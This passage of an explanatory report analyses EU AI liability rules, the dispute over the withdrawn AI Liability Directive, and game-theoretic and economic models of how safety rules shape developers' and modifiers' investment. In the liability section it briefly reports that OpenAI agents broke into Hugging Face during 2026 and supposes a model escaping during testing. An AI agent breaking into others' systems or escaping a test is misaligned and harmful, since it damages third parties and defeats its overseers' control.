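If the app firm turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the AI Act releases the original developer from a provider's duties for that system. But the product liability directive can still make both companies liable for the patient's injury. To avoid liability, the developer would have to show, for instance, that its model was sound and that the defect came from a change outside its control.

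The difference makes sense because an authority checking a product before sale needs one company to be responsible for it, whereas an injured person needs a company that can pay and has little reason to care which. If two providers were responsible for the product before sale, each might leave the testing to the other.

Written exclusions also protect a developer less against a claim for compensation than under the AI Act. A developer that clearly forbids high-risk uses can avoid the Act's duty to help a new provider. But a ban on medical use in the developer's licence is not by itself a defence against the patient's claim, because she never agreed to it. The developer could cite the ban as evidence of the model's intended purpose. The court would also consider foreseeable use, so the ban would be weak evidence if the developer knew its customers were ignoring it.

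### National laws and late transposition

The new product liability directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Some states had started by October 2025, when Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) were tracking national measures in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* still reported that some states had made no progress.

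The delay could matter a great deal to the insulin patient. A directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties, so in a country that hasn't passed a new law, she would have to sue under the old one. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but she might still have to argue that an app is a product. She might also have a claim against the state for failing to pass the new law in time.

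Member states' laws should be very similar once in place because, according to Jones Day, countries generally can't adopt stricter or more lenient rules. National law will still determine how to calculate damages and how companies found liable share the cost.

### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022, the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. National law would have determined which kinds of loss counted. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The client who lost 12,000 euros would still have had to show that the agent's seller was at fault, but the causal link might have been easier to prove.

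The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties backing Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, saying everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

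Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a centre-right member like Kokalari, is among those who see gaps in the law.

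The new product rules already treat AI software that injures a consumer much as they treat a charger that does, so the charger comparison is weaker than it sounds. Kokalari could fairly reply that nobody knows yet how well those rules will work. But the AI Act is a poor substitute for a liability law because its fines don't compensate the people harmed.

Van Sparrentak's demand to cover testing addresses a gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a company, so the product liability directive would give it no compensation for such a break-in. Even a private individual might have no claim against a developer whose model escaped during a test, if the developer could prove that it had neither marketed the model nor put it into service in the EU.

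## Two firms and one safety standard: how the rules change what each firm invests

Liability and safety rules also affect how much companies spend on safety before anyone is hurt. When two companies work on the same product, each considers what the other will do, so a rule for one of them can change what both spend. Economists study this with simplified games, in which they assume what the firms want and know, then prove what profit-seeking firms would do under those assumptions.

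*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses such a game to show that a weak safety standard that applies only to downstream developers can make a product less safe than no standard at all.

### A developer, a specialist and a regulator

The game has two firms. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as the software firm behind the home insurer's claims program, adapts it for one field. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero.

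- β₀ is the safety of the model when the developer hands it over, and β₁ is the safety of the finished product.
- c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for the developer and for the specialist.
- r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in.
- δ is the developer's share of that revenue, between 0 and 1.
- θ₀ and θ₁ are the minimum safety levels that a regulator sets for the developer and the specialist. Zero means no rule.

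The regulator announces the minimums first. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests, and finally the specialist invests. Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. Their payoffs are:

developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each firm receives its share of the revenue and pays for its own improvement. The cost rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much.

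Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which c₀, c₁ and r are all 1. Suppose there is no rule and the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, and it stops at 0.25 because adding more would cost more than it earns. The developer faces the same calculation, so it also invests 0.25. The finished product's safety level is 0.50, and each firm's payoff is 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

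### How a weak minimum backfires

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. This rule gives the developer a new option, even though the product already exceeds 0.49.

1. If the developer invests 0.25 as before, the specialist adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.50, and the developer again gets 0.1875.
2. If the developer had invested nothing when there was no rule, the specialist would still have added only 0.25. The developer would have received half of 0.25, or 0.125, so it was better off investing.
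3. With the rule in place, a specialist that receives an unimproved model has to raise it all the way to 0.49 or leave the market. This costs 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245. It is left with 0.0049, which is barely better than leaving.
4. The developer therefore gets 0.245 without spending anything. This beats 0.1875, so it stops investing, and the product ends up at 0.49.

The product is only slightly less safe here, but a lower minimum reduces safety more. With an equal split, the developer stops investing at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. If the regulator requires 0.38, the product's safety falls to 0.38, almost a quarter below its level without a rule.

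These figures assume an even split. In Laufer and colleagues' calculation, the firms learn of the rule and then choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The developer's share rises to about 88%, its investment is 0.245, and the specialist's payoff falls to zero. The product is again at 0.49. Simulations with three other ways of bargaining also produced the backfire.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some minimum that backfires, provided both firms receive part of the revenue. The proof holds whatever the particular costs, as long as they are squared. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. In these games too, a minimum could backfire when it was just below the level the firms would have reached anyway and fell mostly on the specialist.

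One safety standard often has to cover many trades, so it can fall below what the market already delivers in some of them. In another of the paper's examples, a developer supplies three specialists with different costs and customers. Setting a single minimum for the specialists makes two of the three products less safe and lowers total safety.

The backfire also happens only if the developer would invest in safety without being told to. If the developer would spend nothing on preventing wrong insulin doses, for example, setting a minimum for the app firm cannot make the developer spend less.

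### Why a minimum for both firms works better

The backfire disappears if the developer must also reach 0.25. The developer can then no longer hand over an unimproved model, the specialist adds its usual 0.25, and the product returns to 0.50.

Higher minimums for both firms can leave everyone better off than no rule. The table compares several rules, keeping the equal split. Laufer and colleagues work through the cases with no rule, with a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, and with minimums for both firms. The other two rows apply their formulas.

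| Minimum | Safety when the developer hands over | Safety of the finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

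A strict safety rule for the specialist alone makes the product as safe as minimum standards for both firms would. But the developer then invests only enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. If the developer slightly underestimates the specialist's costs, the specialist leaves and there is no product. With minimum standards for both, each firm earns a third more than it would without a rule.

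The firms could not do this by agreement alone. Suppose the developer invests 0.5 because the specialist has promised to add another 0.5. Once the developer has invested, the specialist does best by adding only 0.25. The specialist then gets 0.3125, and the developer gets 0.125, less than if it had never trusted the promise. A developer that foresees this will not invest 0.5. The rule makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

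The EU's rule for the CV-ranking tool most closely resembles a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist, especially when an exclusion clause frees the original developer from the duty to help.

### A rival game without the backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring result. In this game, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, for instance through lost reputation or fines, and both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. Each firm has a target level of safety and pays for whatever the provider has left undone:

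firm's investment = target − value to the firm of the provider's investment (or zero, if the provider has already reached the target)

Suppose a firm's safety target is equivalent to 100 training examples. The firm adds 40 if the provider contributes 60, and 80 if the provider cuts back to 20. A legal minimum of 90 changes nothing, because the firm would have reached 100 anyway. A minimum of 120 makes the product safer, and Tsoy proves that the provider does not respond by investing less. Setting a minimum for the provider also does not reduce total safety.

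The two games differ in how the specialist reacts to a worse model. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 whatever model it receives, so without a rule, a developer that cuts back ends up with a less safe and less valuable product. The legal minimum protects the developer from that loss. Tsoy's firms make up the difference even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

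Both kinds of behaviour are plausible. A software firm with a fixed testing budget would do the same amount of work on a good model as on a poor one, while a firm that keeps working until its error rate is acceptable would do more work on the poor one. Neither paper measures which is more common, so a regulator can't tell from the theorems alone whether a weak standard would backfire in a given industry.

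Even in Tsoy's game, the provider may invest too little. Its safety work helps every firm that uses the model, but each firm negotiates its fee separately, and the provider captures only part of the benefit. The firms could all gain by jointly paying for more safety, but their separate negotiations don't lead them to do so. Competition, however, generally leads the firms themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

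Tsoy's results leave out catastrophic risks and assume perfect enforcement. The main welfare measure also omits the harm accidents do to consumers. A very strict rule could still drive the provider out of the market.

### What each firm can see

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer knows its customer's costs and which minimum applies to it. A real developer may not even know what the customer is building, as the case of the talking teddy bear showed.

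Their formulas can be extended to this case. Suppose the developer still receives half the revenue and thinks there is an even chance that the 0.49 minimum applies to its customer. It then does best to invest 0.125, half the usual amount. If the minimum applies, the product reaches 0.49. If it doesn't, the specialist adds 0.25 and the product reaches only 0.375, well below the 0.50 it would have reached without the rule. The rule therefore does most of its damage to a product it doesn't cover. A developer that could tell its customers apart would still invest 0.25 for the unregulated one.

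A minimum of 0.25 for the developer also prevents this, whether or not the developer can see how its customers use the model.

The specialist also has to know how safe the model is when it arrives, or it can't tell how much work remains. But no single party in the chain has a complete picture of the system, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes. A specialist that overestimates the model's safety will do too little and may unknowingly fall below the legal minimum.

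The order of moves also matters. In the game, the developer invests once and can't be asked to do more later, but real developers often stay involved. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that they also sell the computing power for fine-tuning. This could make investing less in the model more attractive, since a customer that has to repair a poor model will buy more training. But a developer that wants the customer to renew its contract has a reason to provide a better model.

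### Care that nobody can verify

A legal minimum works only if somebody can tell whether a firm has met it, and much of the work that makes AI safer is hard to check from outside. For example, a customer can see that a developer published a safety report, but not how hard its staff looked for faults.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups whose members share the proceeds of their work. Suppose the model developer and the software firm can each take a precaution that costs 60,000 euros and raises their joint revenue by 100,000. Both precautions are worth taking. But if the firms split the revenue equally, each pays 60,000 for its precaution and gets back only 50,000, so neither takes it.

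Changing the split doesn't solve the problem, because each firm would need more than 60% of the extra revenue and the shares can't add up to more than 100%. A more elaborate contract that divides all the revenue between the firms also fails, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof. If revenue falls short, nobody knows which firm was careless, so the contract has to punish both. Each punishment must be at least 60,000 to be worth avoiding, which makes 120,000 in total. But one missing precaution lowers revenue by only 100,000, and the firms' combined losses can't exceed that if the contract always pays out everything they earn.

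The remedy is to let some of the money go to an outsider. The contract could pay each firm 90,000 if revenue rises by the full 200,000, and nothing otherwise. Each firm would then spend 60,000 to get 90,000. But after a failure, the firms would want to cancel the contract and share the remaining 100,000, and if they expect to do so, the threat of getting nothing no longer works.

Liability has the same weakness when companies share the damages for one injury. Suppose a court always makes the insulin app's maker pay 60% of a 60,000-euro claim and the model's developer 40%. A precaution that would certainly prevent the injury is then worth only 36,000 euros to the app's maker, which would refuse to pay 50,000 for it. Fines can correct this because firms pay them to the state in addition to compensation. A court can also divide the damages according to how careful each firm was, but it then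 needs evidence of their care.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) lists three remedies: monitoring, penalties, and letting one party keep whatever remains after the others have been paid. A flat licence fee is an example of the third, because the software firm keeps everything it earns beyond the fee. The firm therefore gains the full benefit of its own care, but the developer gains nothing from a safer product until the next negotiation. Of the three remedies, only monitoring reveals which firm was careless. For a fine-tuned model, an outside tester could run the before-and-after check on refusals.

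### Modifiers that cannot pay

Liability also deters a firm much less when the firm has few assets. A party is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. The most this person can lose is $30,000, so an accident that costs $100,000 is no worse for them than one that costs $30,000.

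A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to take precautions. Suppose a three-person company with $30,000 in assets fine-tunes a model that has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A $2,000 test would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5,000. But under strict liability the company can lose only its $30,000, so the test would save it just 5% of that, or $1,500. Since the test costs more than it would save the company, the company doesn't run it.

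Under a fault-based (negligence) rule, the same company might run the test. If the law requires only the test, a company that runs it escapes liability, which saves 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. Shavell proves that for this reason, over a certain range of wealth, firms with limited assets take more care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Those with very few assets take too little care under either rule. The result assumes that a court can tell whether a firm took proper care, and a negligence rule leaves people injured by a careful firm without compensation.

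The EU's new product liability rules are strict, so a small app firm that couldn't pay full damages has the weaker incentive to invest in safety. But an injured person may also be able to collect damages from the model's developer, which gives the developer a reason to check whether its customers could pay.

Insurance could cover harm that small firms can't afford to pay for, but they have little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if the person with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both can improve safety but can also shut out firms whose work would have been worth the risk. Compulsory insurance tends to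 make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and link the terms to them. Otherwise, it can make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents.

Evidence for this remedy comes from oil and gas drilling. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy insurance for damage that their own assets would not cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety record. Using state records, Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small drillers produced less and did substantially less environmental damage as a result of the law. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

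An insurer can look up a driller's past spills, but a firm that fine-tunes models may have no record and may change its product every month. The insurer could still make cover conditional on tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Compulsory insurance would work best for companies that sell to businesses, since their customers could ask for proof of cover. It would not reach the anonymous operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun, or a hobbyist who uploads an image model.

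### When it pays not to look

Some rules hold a company responsible only for what it knew, as Colorado's new law does for component makers. Such rules can make testing a bad investment, even though they seem fair, because a company can become responsible for the problems a test reveals.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a firm's fine-tuning has introduced a serious fault. If it has, the fault will cause 100,000 euros of harm unless the firm repairs it for 30,000. A test that would reveal the fault costs 5,000.

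If the firm is liable whether or not it knew about a fault, skipping the test costs it 20,000 on average. Running the test costs 5,000, plus a one-in-five chance of a 30,000 repair, which comes to 11,000 on average, so the firm runs it. If the firm is liable only for faults it knows about, skipping the test costs it nothing, so it doesn't test, and its customers bear an expected loss of 20,000.

Lawmakers can remove this advantage by holding a company responsible for what a reasonable firm would have found, or by requiring the test. Either way, someone has to decide which tests are reasonable. A court would find this easier for a loss of refusals after fine-tuning, which researchers have documented for years, than for a fault that nobody has seen before. Lawmakers could also reduce the penalty for firms that test and report what they find, but if they reduced it too much, a firm could pay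 for a test and leave the fault in place.

### Reputation, indemnities and insurers

Firms have reasons to be careful besides regulation and lawsuits. Customers may avoid a company whose product has hurt someone, and a business that buys AI can demand protection in its contract.

Reputation can affect a supplier even if the public has never heard of it. In Tsoy's main analysis, accidents do not directly damage the provider's reputation, but it still has a reason to invest because firms that lose money through accidents will pay more for a safer model. This works only if buyers can tell which model is safer before they choose, and if the buyer loses something when an accident happens. An insurer, for example, might save money by wrongly refusing a claim, unless the householder complains.

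An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began offering business customers indemnities against certain copyright claims over their AI products. This gives the developer a financial reason to prevent those claims. The indemnities have conditions, such as keeping the developer's filters on, so a customer that makes the system riskier by repurposing it may also lose the protection. A copyright indemnity also doesn't cover injuries, such as harm from a wrong dose.

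*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more general limit of contracts, which divide losses between the provider and the deployer but not with the person harmed. If neither firm expects that person to sue, the firms have no loss to divide. The paper also warns that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little.

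Insurers have begun to withdraw from some of these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Losing cover may make a large company safer, because it then pays for its own accidents. For a small modifier, losing cover is more likely to be harmful, because the firm still can't lose more than it owns, the people it injures have no insurer to collect from, and no insurer requires testing as a condition of cover. A specialised AI policy could require testing, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy one voluntarily.

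### Who answers after harm

The effect of reputation depends partly on whether anyone expects the company to explain itself. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for such explanations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, downloaded in March 2025.

The database's editors tagged responses in only 48 of the incidents. They were looking for public acknowledgements from companies that had built or used the systems, but most of the 163 tagged reports contained none. Five were official statements that a company volunteered. In other cases, a company answered a journalist or a regulator, often by blaming someone else. Epic answered criticism of its sepsis model by pointing out that hospitals could adapt it to their own practice. Sports Illustrated's publisher blamed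 an outside supplier for articles by allegedly fake authors.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Neither the builder nor the user was known in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most of these unattributed incidents were deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, schools and politicians, who demanded action because they had nobody to hold to account.

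Richards and colleagues found no response from a large technology company in incidents where another business had used its language model. These companies sometimes responded when the chatbot was their own. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, and Google acknowledged errors in Gemini's pictures of historical figures. This fits the idea that a supplier's reputation suffers less when a customer's name is on the product.

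It is weak evidence, though. Only one incident in twenty had any tagged response, so finding none in a smaller group is not surprising. The database relies on news reports, almost all in English, and a few people submitted many of them. Richards and colleagues accept that the database can't show how common such incidents or responses are. It also can't show changes a company made without announcing them.

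Outside pressure made some difference in the cases compared. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company's own system had harmed users. Lawmakers or regulators held the company to account in three of these, and the responses in the other four were mostly insubstantial. Microsoft also opened a formal investigation within a month when an organisation was harmed, but Tay's users got a blog post. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a company's concern for its reputation protects people best when they have some other power over the company.

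OpenAI suspended the teddy bear's maker eight months after Richards and colleagues downloaded their data. The suspension shows that a supplier can act quickly against a customer once outsiders have exposed a problem with the customer's product.
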